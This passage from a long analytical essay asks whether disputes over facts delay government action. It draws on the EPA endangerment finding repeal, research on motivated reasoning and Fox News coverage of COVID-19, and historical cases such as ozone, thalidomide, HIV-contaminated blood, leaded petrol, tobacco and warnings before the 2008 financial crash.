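The EPA dropped most of its reliance on the disputed report but kept the conclusion, which suggests that doubts about the science did not drive the decision. States and environmental groups complained to the court in July 2026 that the agency had replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule, according to Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. Menton opposes climate regulation and considers the complaint trivial, and agencies often revise their reasoning after public comments. Trump still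 called climate regulation "a giant scam", and some of his supporters may reject the science mainly to show which side they are on, a possibility that experiments on partisan belief have tested. But the scientific consensus mattered more in court than in the White House, because a legal challenge would have been easier to win if the agency had disputed the evidence.

The repeal may also hurt the industries it freed from regulation. Grist's *Trump Just Killed the EPA’s Ability to Fight Climate Change* points out that federal regulation has protected carmakers and oil companies from a patchwork of state rules and private lawsuits. They could lose that protection if the courts uphold the repeal.

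On 5 October 2026 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people challenge it (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). That decision does not settle whether the repeal is lawful. If the repeal survives, a future president who wanted to restore the limits would have to restart the scientific and legal process, which could take years even though the scientific question has an answer.

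## Do disputes over facts cause inaction or only express opposed interests?

The repeal of the American endangerment finding hardly depended on who was right about the science. If most disputes over facts have as little effect on policy, winning them will rarely make a government act sooner.

Some scholars think most disputes over facts only express opposed interests. They argue that people dispute facts because they dislike what would follow from accepting them. Someone who hates taxes has a reason to doubt that a problem exists if the usual remedy is a tax, and if he loses one argument he will find another. Other scholars think that people mostly act on what they believe to be true. Someone who thinks a virus is no worse than flu will go to a concert whatever her politics, and she might have stayed at home if she had heard a more accurate account.

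### Why more science may not settle a dispute

Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that research on a controversial subject often gives each side more facts to choose from. Climate change affects energy, farming, wildlife and wealth, and researchers in each field study it differently, so opponents can often both cite sound work. Sarewitz concludes that a society must settle its conflicts over values through politics before science can help much.

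Sarewitz compares environmental disputes with the 2000 presidential election in Florida. In the initial count of almost six million votes, George W. Bush led Al Gore by about 1,800. Officials had left out more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show votes for several candidates or for none. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either man could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. The Supreme Court ended the dispute without establishing the true total, and the country broadly accepted the result. He doubts that a team of statisticians, engineers and psychologists could have settled it as quickly or as legitimately.

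But a court can't settle how much the planet will warm the way it can settle who becomes president. Strong enough evidence can also end a dispute between rivals. The argument in Florida lasted only because the margin was about 0.03% of the vote. If Bush had led by 100,000 votes, Gore would almost certainly have conceded, even though their interests would have been just as opposed.

Sarewitz's example of genetically modified food is more convincing. In many European countries, most people surveyed said they would not buy it even if it were safe, environmentally friendly and cheaper than other food. They distrusted the companies selling it and worried about what it would do to European farming. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict such imports only on the basis of scientific risk assessments, so governments had to present these worries as arguments about risk. More safety research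 could not resolve those worries. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar point and adds that science is a poor substitute for political debate because often only credentialed experts can take part.

Sarewitz also points out that the US passed its main environmental laws around 1970, when scientists knew much less about the environment than they did by the time politicians attacked those laws. This shows that a political consensus can lead to action without much science. It is harder to show that science makes disputes worse. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an article in *Slate*, says that after 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research, the political fight over climate change was more bitter than ever. But governments also started to propose expensive remedies during those years, which alone could explain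 the bitterness.

### Changing the remedy

If people reject a fact because they dislike the proposed remedy, they should be more likely to accept it when they like the remedy. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same scientific statement about how much the world would warm this century, along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as stated. When the remedy relied on the free market, such as new green technology, 55% agreed (Duke Today, *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently*, 2014). The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

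Liberals also took a problem less seriously when they disliked the remedy, in this case looser gun control. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) reports that they were much more worried about violent intruders after reading that gun control would reduce such violence than after reading that it would increase it.

The effect of 33 percentage points is large, but 45% of Republicans still did not accept the warming estimate when it came with a remedy they were likely to favour. Campbell and Kay therefore say that dislike of the solutions may explain part of Republicans' scepticism, and they add that larger samples would give a clearer picture. The experiment measured what people said just after reading a short text, so it can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would change a vote.

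### Do knowledgeable people disagree less?

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10, and tested them on basic science and mathematical word problems. People with higher scores rated the risk slightly lower. If doubts about climate change came from ignorance, people who know more science should rate the risk higher.

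The survey also measured people's values. Those who favoured social hierarchy and disliked interference with individuals rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those with the opposite values, egalitarian and communitarian, rated it at 7.4. People with more scientific knowledge and skill with numbers worried slightly less in the first group and slightly more in the second. The gap between the groups was therefore widest among their best-informed members, as it was for nuclear power.

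Kahan and colleagues suggest that people hold their beliefs about climate change because they personally gain from them. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose her friends. In their examples, colleagues might avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who admits to being anxious about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. Each is better off agreeing with the people nearby, but the country suffers when everyone chooses beliefs this way. Someone who is good with evidence is also better at explaining away the parts that her group dislikes. The political scientist Arthur Lupia told Science News, in *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, that some of the most knowledgeable critics listen to experts only to prepare counterarguments.

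Kahan and colleagues think false beliefs do great harm, because people fail to agree on information they all need. They advise using messengers from different cultural groups and proposing remedies that fit different groups' values. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the researcher Megan Mullin similarly pointed to evidence that debating policy before science might help.

The survey is better evidence that values predict worry than that knowledge widens the divide. Knowledge and numeracy accounted for only about 1% of the differences in worry within each group, while the two groups' averages were more than four points apart. The question also mixed facts with values, because two people who expect the same warming can disagree about how serious a risk it is. Kahan and colleagues say that their explanation needs experimental tests. In a later study of a large representative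 sample of Americans, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested the idea that skill with numbers makes people more partisan, and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning.

### Honest people with different starting points

Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning is also consistent with people sincerely trying to be accurate but trusting different sources.

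Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that climate change is dangerous, and both read a scientific report that says it is. Anna thinks scientists would be four times as likely to write this if it were true as if it were false, so she raises her estimate to 80%. Ben thinks they would write it either way, so he stays at 50%. After a second, independent report, Anna is at 94% and Ben is still at 50%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believe about scientists, and neither has thought about the remedy. People like Anna and Ben will therefore disagree more if they read these reports than if they read nothing, which is the pattern Kahan and colleagues found.

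Distrust might explain Campbell and Kay's results too. A Republican who sees a warming estimate next to a carbon tax proposal may suspect that campaigners for the tax produced the estimate. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the scientists had no part in choosing the remedy. If Republicans' beliefs still depended on the remedy, distrust of the scientists would be a poor explanation.

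It matters which explanation is right, because Ben might change his mind if a scientist he trusts reported the same findings, or if he could check the data himself. Someone who is avoiding a tax would probably find a reason to reject that evidence too. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, since people may distrust a source because its findings are unwelcome.

Corrections to politicians' claims offer another test. *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments from the 2016 American election campaign in which people read journalists' fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on what they thought of him.

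This is evidence that partisans do not simply refuse unwelcome corrections. It also shows that people can accept a fact without changing a political choice. But voters have many reasons for supporting a candidate, and few would abandon one over a single wrong statistic. Testing whether facts matter to decisions requires a decision that depends closely on the disputed fact, such as whether to avoid crowds during an epidemic.

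### Two presenters on the same channel

Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson presented consecutive evening programmes on Fox News in early 2020, each with about four million viewers a day. Both were conservative and broadly supported Trump's policies. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, compared transcripts from 2019 by computer and found that the two programmes covered similar subjects in similar ways. But their coverage of the coronavirus was very different at first. Carlson spent much of his 28 January programme on the threat and returned to it throughout February. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against the government. By mid-March, after Trump had declared a national emergency, both were treating it as serious.

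Viewers seem to rely on opinion programmes for facts. In a separate experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues offered regular cable news viewers a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases on a past date. Before guessing, viewers could choose a clip from a news programme or an opinion programme. About 75% of Fox News viewers and 60% of viewers of the liberal channel MSNBC chose an opinion programme, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no significant difference.

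In April 2020 researchers asked 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or over who watched Fox News when they had first changed their behaviour because of the virus, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling travel. Hannity's viewers said they had done so about four and a half days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's more than three days earlier. But people who did not want to worry about the virus might have preferred Hannity, and respondents might have misremembered the date.

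To deal with this, Bursztyn and colleagues used chance differences in how well Hannity's time slot matched local viewing habits. Suppose that 60% of homes in some towns, and 40% in others, have a television on when Hannity airs. If Fox News has 30% of the audience, about 18% of homes in the first towns and 12% in the second will see Hannity, a difference of six percentage points. If Fox has only 10% of the audience, the difference is two points. Watching television at that hour might be linked to the spread of the virus for other reasons, and so might liking Fox News, so the researchers controlled for each separately. They then used the extra audience that Hannity gained where both were common, and they excluded his own viewers when measuring each habit.

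In a comparison of about 3,100 American counties, those where Hannity's audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's had more than a third more confirmed cases by 14 March. They also had 26% more deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April. The difference in cases faded and was no longer detectable in April.

The presenters' accounts differed most in mid-February, their viewers' behaviour in early March, cases in mid-March, and deaths about two weeks later. This timing is strong evidence that the coverage made the difference, because long-standing differences between the audiences, such as health or attitudes to science, would not have produced effects that appeared and shrank in that order.

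The size of the effect is less certain. The 26% figure has a 95% range of roughly 10% to 42%, and a simpler comparison without the scheduling method put the difference at about 4% on the same date. Many counties had few or no deaths by then, so the percentages are based on small numbers. Bursztyn and colleagues also found little difference in how many people stayed at home, and it was not statistically significant in a second set of phone data. They think most of the effect came from people keeping their distance and avoiding large events, which they could measure only by asking people.

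Hannity's account followed a partisan argument that concern about the virus was an attack on Trump. His viewers had no interest in falling ill, and half of the channel's evening audience was 68 or older. So a dispute can express the political interests of the people who start it and also cause inaction among those who believe them. Fossil-fuel companies' campaigns to stress scientific uncertainty worked in a similar way.

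Better information may not have the same effect on policy. Viewers who washed their hands more or skipped a concert bore most of the burden and received much of the benefit, which is not true of a voter who accepts a carbon tax. The virus was also new, so few people had yet made an opinion about it part of their political identity.

### A working rule

One question that can help to tell whether a factual dispute is delaying action or hiding a conflict of interests is whether the parties would still disagree about the danger if the remedy were free. Asking whether they would act is not enough, because almost anyone will agree to a free remedy. In the simple model from the first section, a person who believes the risk is 2% and one who believes it is 10% would both act if acting cost nothing. If the parties' estimates of the danger move closer together once the remedy is free, the cost was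 influencing their beliefs, as it seems to have influenced some Republicans in Campbell and Kay's experiment.

The other test is to ask each side what evidence would change its mind. People who only distrust each other's sources should be able to name some, while people defending their group's position will struggle.

| Would they still disagree about the danger if the remedy were free? | Can they name evidence that would change their minds? | Likely obstacle | What might help |
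|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Dislike of the remedy | A cheaper remedy, or compensation for those who lose |
| Yes | Yes | Ignorance or distrust | Evidence from a source both sides trust |
| Yes | No | Identity or values | A political settlement, or messengers from the doubters' own group |

People who would reject a remedy even if it were free are not necessarily disputing the facts. Many Europeans would have refused genetically modified food at any price, but safety data could not have changed their minds because their objection was not about risk.

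Asking each side what evidence would change its mind can mislead, because a company that gains from delay can name evidence that will take ten years to collect. The evidence therefore has to be available before the decision is due, and both sides should write down in advance what would count and agree on how to interpret it. In autumn 2020, reported cases fell short of Patrick Vallance's warning, but new restrictions and undetected infections made it hard to tell how wrong he had been.

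People also may not know their own motives, so asking them whether they would believe in a danger if the remedy were free is less reliable than Campbell and Kay's method. A government could instead show two random groups of voters the same evidence, propose a different remedy to each, and compare what they believe about the danger. If their beliefs differ greatly, more research on the danger is unlikely to end the dispute.

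## When has settled science led to quick action?

If disputed facts are a major cause of delay, we would expect governments to act soon after scientists agree. Governments signed the treaty that protects the ozone layer before the evidence about what was destroying the ozone became strong, though people often cite it as proof that agreement among scientists leads to quick action. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy ozone, and by 2017 the world had phased out 99% of them.

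### The order of events on ozone

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous because they were so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy another.

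The idea that CFCs destroy ozone began as a prediction from chemistry, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told a Senate panel that the idea was purely speculative. The company also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health.

Americans acted on the prediction anyway. Within a few years they had cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1977 Congress let the EPA regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer, so the agency did not need proof. The table gives the dates of what followed, many of them taken from *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), a statement to the Senate by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator.

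| Date | State of the evidence | What governments and companies did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1978 | Prediction only | The US bans CFCs as propellants in most spray cans |
| 1982–83 | American scientists cut their forecast of long-term ozone loss, eventually to 2–4% | DuPont has stopped funding research on substitutes |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that ozone over Antarctica falls by about 40% each spring, cause unproven | Governments have just signed a convention that sets no limits on CFCs |
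| September 1986 | Cause still disputed | DuPont and an American industry alliance accept international limits |
| 16 September 1987 | Cause still disputed, with an expedition in Antarctica to investigate | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998 |
| About two weeks later | The expedition reports high levels of chlorine and record ozone loss | None |
| 14 March 1988 | No change | The US Senate unanimously approves the treaty |
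| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports that ozone has also thinned over the northern hemisphere | None |
| 24 March 1988 | No change | DuPont says it will stop making CFCs, but gives no date |
| June 1990 | Few scientists still doubt the role of CFCs | Governments agree to end CFC production by 2000 |

The ozone "hole" over Antarctica alarmed the negotiators, but Benedick says most scientists treated it as an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it could have had natural causes. Hoffman and Wells, in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons*, say the negotiators also did not take into account the early signs of ozone loss across the globe. Sunstein lists the 1988 panel among the assessments that "helped to pave the way" for the treaty, but the panel reported six months after the signing.

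Even the panel may not have settled whether CFCs were responsible. Benedick says the panel implicated them beyond dispute, while Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, says it showed a consensus that ozone was declining but not about the cause. Newspapers at the time reported that CFCs were "probably" responsible.

### What made the ozone treaty possible

The discovery of the ozone hole changed the politics more than the science. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call it a political trigger and argue that a frightening image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend never could have. But European governments saw the same image and still resisted cuts to CFCs. The American public was not especially worried either. In a poll taken just after the Montreal Protocol, ozone ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, according to Pielke, in *Technological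 Chicken and Regulatory Egg*.

European governments had the same evidence as the American government but refused to ban CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s. They called the science speculative, even though European companies were already selling CFC-free sprays in the US. The British company ICI was one of the largest CFC producers, and CFC exports earned Britain a lot of foreign currency. Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction written on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. The European doubts may have been sincere, but they also served European economic interests.

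Sunstein argues that the American position followed from American costs and benefits. He cites the EPA's estimates for the US, in 1985 dollars, as reported by the economist Scott Barrett. Meeting the treaty's requirements would cost $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, would be $3,575 billion if other countries joined and $1,373 billion if the US acted alone.

By these figures, the US would gain about 65 times what it spent even if every other country did nothing. Acting alone was worthwhile if the theory had more than about a 1.5% chance of being right, which helps explain why governments did not need settled science. The estimated benefits run to 2165 and depend on debatable assumptions, but even if the estimate were ten times too high, the benefits would still be more than six times the cost. For climate change, by contrast, each country gets only a small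 share of the benefit of its own emissions cuts.

President Ronald Reagan's economic advisers did a similar calculation in May 1987, as his cabinet argued over whether to support deep cuts. In a memo included in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), they estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 79,000. Some officials, led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, still opposed the further cut, and critics mocked the suggestion that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan approved the stronger position in late June.

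The advisers' memo probably helped keep the American position from collapsing, but it did not create that position. The US had already proposed cuts of 95% in December 1986, and DuPont had changed its position three months earlier. An article on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of reducing the history to an "imaginary application" of cost-benefit analysis. That is too harsh, since Reagan's advisers did such an analysis. But the benefits of acting were also large in 1980, when the EPA proposed limits on other uses of CFCs but failed to get them, so costs and benefits alone don't explain why the treaty came in 1987.

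The change in DuPont's interests fits the timing better. The 1978 ban had left American producers with spare factories and low prices while their European rivals continued to sell CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, but customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs. An international limit would force customers to switch and would also apply to DuPont's European rivals. The higher price would matter little to the public, since a tenfold increase would add only $9 to the cost of making a $500 refrigerator that contained $1 worth of CFCs.

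Researchers disagree about whether the substitutes existed by 1987. Pielke points out that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tracked patents and scientific articles on 14 possible substitutes and compared them with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. There were few patents on the substitutes before 1987. The treaty was associated with a 400% increase in patents, or about 135% by another statistical method. The increase was gradual, which is evidence against the theory that companies were hiding finished inventions until they could profit from them.

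These findings are compatible, because chemists knew which molecules looked promising long before they knew how to make them cheaply, whether they were toxic, or how to use them in existing machines. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were already available, and often cheaper. Substitutes for refrigeration were only a good prospect when governments signed the treaty, which gave companies a reason to develop them.

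DuPont's reversal in 1988 is the best evidence that the facts themselves mattered. In February three senators reminded the company of its old promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to stop making CFCs because the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic" reductions. He changed his mind within three weeks, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. DuPont's factories, profits and prospects for substitutes can hardly have changed in that time.

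But DuPont's circumstances made it easier to persuade. The treaty had already limited the future of CFCs, which brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of the company's revenue. DuPont told reporters that it hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years, according to *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* in the Los Angeles Times. The senators' letter had embarrassed the company, though it said the letter had not affected its decision. The British government also changed course within days of new evidence, the Imperial College report of March 2020, and it too had come under growing public pressure.

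### Thalidomide

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal started selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. On 15 November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, warned the company that the drug seemed to be causing severe malformations in babies. Grünenthal first offered to add a warning to the label. On 26 November a newspaper published Lenz's suspicions, and the company withdrew the drug at once, less than two weeks after his warning.

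Lenz had asked mothers which drugs they had taken and found that many had used thalidomide, but others had yet to confirm the link, so the science was not settled. As with ozone, stopping meant a small loss compared with the possible harm, because patients could take other sedatives and Grünenthal had other products to sell.

Most of the delay came before those two weeks. Grünenthal had been receiving reports of nerve damage in adults since 1959 but kept promoting the drug. Doctors in several cities saw babies with the same rare malformations, but West Germany had no national register of birth defects that would have shown how many there were. The drug caused malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

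The US avoided most of this harm without knowing about the birth defects. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval from September 1960 because she wanted better evidence of safety, particularly about nerve damage. American law kept a new drug off the market until the FDA was satisfied, so uncertainty delayed its sale, whereas in West Germany, where the drug was already on sale, the same uncertainty delayed its withdrawal.

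Other countries acted at different speeds on the same news. Canada left thalidomide on sale until March 1962, and Japan did not recall it until that September. Their regulators could have read about Lenz's findings in November 1961, so a lack of published evidence does not explain the delays.

### HIV in donated blood

The US licensed the first test for HIV antibodies on 2 March 1985, and blood banks were screening almost all donations within months. This is the clearest case of quick action. Scientists already agreed that HIV caused AIDS, the test was affordable, and a single agency could approve it.

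But there had been good reason to suspect donated blood since 1982. That July the CDC reported AIDS in three men with haemophilia, who relied on clotting products made from the blood of thousands of donors. In December it reported a case in a baby who had received blood from a donor who later developed the disease. At a meeting in January 1983, CDC staff suggested testing donations for signs of past hepatitis B infection, which most people with AIDS also had. The blood banks objected that the evidence was weak and the test would reject a lot of healthy blood. Most banks did not adopt it, but Stanford University's blood bank started using a different indirect test that summer.

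In 1995 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that officials and blood banks had repeatedly chosen the least aggressive option they could justify. It estimated that HIV had infected over 12,000 transfusion recipients and more than half of the 16,000 Americans with haemophilia. Many of them caught the virus before anyone knew that blood could carry it, so stricter rules in 1983 would have prevented only some of the infections.

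This delay had several causes. Nobody had confidently identified the virus until 1984, so people lacked both knowledge of the cause and the means to test for it directly. The blood banks also had a motive to doubt the danger, because they feared losing donors and public trust. Manufacturers of clotting products had a similar motive, because they had money at stake.

Incentives could still delay screening once the test existed. The French government delayed approving an American test while a French competitor finished its own, and did not require screening until August 1985. In 1999, a court tried three former ministers over the scandal, acquitting two and convicting the third without punishing him. The UK started screening in October 1985, seven months after the US.

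### Leaded petrol

From 1923, refiners added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and sales stopped while the US Surgeon General investigated. In 1926 his committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended more research. The industry paid for most of that research for the next four decades. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead occurred naturally in the human body and was harmless below a certain level.

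In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. The EPA issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. It cut lead to nearly zero in 1986, and a complete ban on leaded petrol for road cars took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country still selling leaded petrol, stopped in 2021.

The evidence got stronger in between. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their teeth had lower IQ scores. National surveys showed that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol declined. This evidence helped the EPA tighten the limits after the Reagan administration considered relaxing them.

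Regulators first limited lead in petrol partly because of evidence of harm and partly to protect catalytic converters. New cars needed converters to meet pollution standards from 1975, and lead ruins converters. So General Motors, which had helped to introduce leaded petrol, now needed unleaded petrol. The companies that made the lead additive sued the EPA and lost in 1976. The court held that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm.

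### Tobacco

Two large studies in 1950, one American and one British, linked smoking to lung cancer. In the British study, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 who did not. Two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In 1954, American tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to fund research. The line "doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 internal memo from one of the companies.

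The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress required a mild warning on packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. It did not give the FDA power to regulate cigarettes until 2009, 59 years after the first strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer.

Individuals responded sooner than governments. Many British doctors gave up smoking in the 1950s and 1960s, well before most other men. In the US, the share of adults who smoked fell from 42% in 1965 to about 25% in 1990, although cigarettes were still easy to buy. A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit herself, so learning the facts gives her a strong reason to quit. A politician who restricted cigarettes would anger tobacco companies, tobacco farmers and many voters, and most of the lives would be saved decades later.

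### What five cases can show

| Case | Time from strong evidence to action | Who bore the cost | Was there a substitute? | Could one body decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Under two weeks | One manufacturer | Yes, other sedatives | Yes, the manufacturer or state officials |
| HIV in blood, US | About two years from the first transfusion case, then months once a test existed | Blood banks, patients and insurers | No test until 1985, only indirect tests | Yes, the FDA |
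| Ozone, worldwide | 13 years from the prediction to the treaty, which came six months before the panel's report | A few chemical companies and their customers | Yes for sprays, partly for refrigeration | No, but five companies in four countries dominated production |
| Leaded petrol, US | 8 years from Patterson's paper to the first limits, 21 to near-elimination | Refiners, additive makers and drivers | Yes, at a slightly higher price | Only after the EPA opened in 1970 |
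| Tobacco, US | 21 years to the broadcasting ban, 59 to FDA regulation | Companies, farmers and addicted smokers | No good one | No, Congress had to pass laws |

Whether ozone or lead got the faster response depends on the starting date used for lead. Action on ozone came 13 years after the first serious warning. The first limits on lead came eight years after the first serious warning about it, but 49 years after the deaths of 1924. A historian could reasonably use either date for lead.

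No column of the table cleanly separates quick responses from slow ones. Leaded petrol had a substitute, and the EPA could act against it after 1970, but the agency took until 1986 to nearly eliminate it. Whether the companies that bore the cost had something else to sell may explain the difference better. Grünenthal had other drugs and DuPont expected to sell substitutes, whereas the tobacco companies had little besides cigarettes. The makers of lead additives fought the limits, while carmakers, who needed unleaded petrol, supported the change.

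Still, anyone who already knows how the cases turned out can find a feature that fits five of them. A feature that has nothing to do with speed, and has a 50% chance of being present in each case, has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the split between quick and slow cases. A researcher who considers 20 such features, all independent of each other, has a 47% chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly.

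Five cases are, however, enough to refute a general rule. Governments can act before the science is settled, as they did on ozone, and can be slow to act after it is settled, as they were on tobacco. We can't tell from these cases how often either happens, especially since they are famous partly because they ended in a dramatic success or a scandal.

Comparisons within a case are more informative because they hold most of the evidence constant. European governments read the same papers on CFCs as the Americans, Japan learned about thalidomide when West Germany did, and France knew that the American blood test existed. Each time, some governments waited longer than others despite having the same published facts. DuPont is the opposite case, because its interests stayed nearly the same between 4 and 24 March 1988 while the evidence changed. New facts can therefore produce a quick response,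 at least from a company that already has a way out of its old business.

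## Were the warnings before these crises as clear as they look now?

The 1974 warning about CFCs was specific enough for other scientists to check. People also cite warnings made years before the 2008 crash and the COVID-19 pandemic. If those warnings were equally clear, the officials who ignored them have little excuse. Ignoring them is easier to understand if they were vague, or if they were a few among many warnings about crises that never happened.

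### Three warnings about finance

Golub, Kaya and Reay, writing on VoxEU, name three prominent warnings that regulators had before the crash. One came from Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, who spoke at the annual central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2003. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, Borio and White (2004) argued that a central bank that responds only to inflation may let debt and asset prices build up, because a boom can last for years without raising the price of ordinary goods. They claimed only that this view was "reasonable and deserves further study". Their recent American example was the boom in investment and share prices that had ended in 2000, not the housing boom.

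An earlier paper by Borio and Philip Lowe, *Asset Prices, Financial and Monetary Stability* (2002), was more definite. They found that fast credit growth combined with large rises in asset prices seems to make a financial crisis more likely. The US had both by 2005, so a regulator who applied this finding would have known the risk had risen, but not when a crisis would come.

The investor Warren Buffett was blunter, calling derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" in his annual letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders (2003). He explained that many contracts require a company whose credit rating falls to hand over collateral immediately, which can leave it short of cash and lead to further downgrades. AIG collapsed in much this way in September 2008. But Buffett gave no date, and his examples came from energy companies, not mortgages. He conceded that his fear of catastrophes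 might make him "unduly apprehensive", and Berkshire itself sometimes used derivatives on a large scale.

Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, worried that fund managers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks that rarely go wrong, such as selling guarantees against default, because they earn much more when they do well and lose little when they do badly. If such a risk did go wrong, banks might be unable to supply the cash that markets needed. Rajan thought changes in finance might have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown", and said nobody would know whether the worry was serious until something tested the system. One of his remedies was to make managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay invested in their own funds until a year after they left. That might not have helped much in 2005, because mortgage managers were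 confident enough in the housing market to buy second homes themselves.

Other experts publicly disagreed with these warnings. *Derivatives divide financial sages Greenspan, Buffet* (Seattle Times, 2003) reported that Alan Greenspan thought derivatives had made a financial crisis less likely. Donald Kohn, whom one economist later counted among the few Fed officials who understood the crisis in 2008, replied to Rajan at the same conference. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), he said that 18 years of observing Greenspan's approach had strongly influenced his view. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise largely misguided. In 2005, an official who wanted to follow expert opinion would have found experts on both sides, and Rajan himself thought a meltdown unlikely.

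### Finding the people who were right

Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, searched for more specific warnings. With enough commentators guessing, some will be right by luck, so he included only analysts who explained their reasoning, linked a fall in house prices to a recession, made the prediction publicly themselves and gave it some timing. Twelve people qualified. He excluded Rajan and Borio because they had not said when trouble might come.

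Bezemer's own evidence shows that the warnings were loosely timed. Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, predicted in 2001 that a housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future" and cause a deep recession, which began more than six years later. Dean Baker, an economist in Washington, sold his apartment in May 2004 because he expected prices to plummet, but they kept rising in his neighbourhood until November 2005. He also forecast that the American economy would shrink by 0.7% in 2007, but it grew by about 2%, and the recession began that December. Steve Keen warned in 2006 that Australia might already be in a recession, but Australia did not have one until 2020, by the usual definition of two quarters of falling output.

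Bezemer argues that the twelve were not just lucky, because they shared an approach that tracked who owed what to whom, which standard economic models left out. This fits David Stockton's admission that much of the turmoil in financial markets did not feed into the Fed's models. But people who worry about debt often do so for years, so a group that shares a theory can eventually be right just by repeating the same warning. To test the argument, Bezemer would have had to find everyone who used this approach and count how often they predicted a crisis that did not come.

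Forecasters who correctly predict a rare event may be worse than others on average. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, showed this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in *The Wall Street Journal*. Forecasters who overreact to a single sign predict rare events more often than those who weigh all the evidence, so they are more likely to be right when one occurs, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains. In the published forecasts of interest rates and inflation, the people closest to the conventional view were the most accurate overall, according to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

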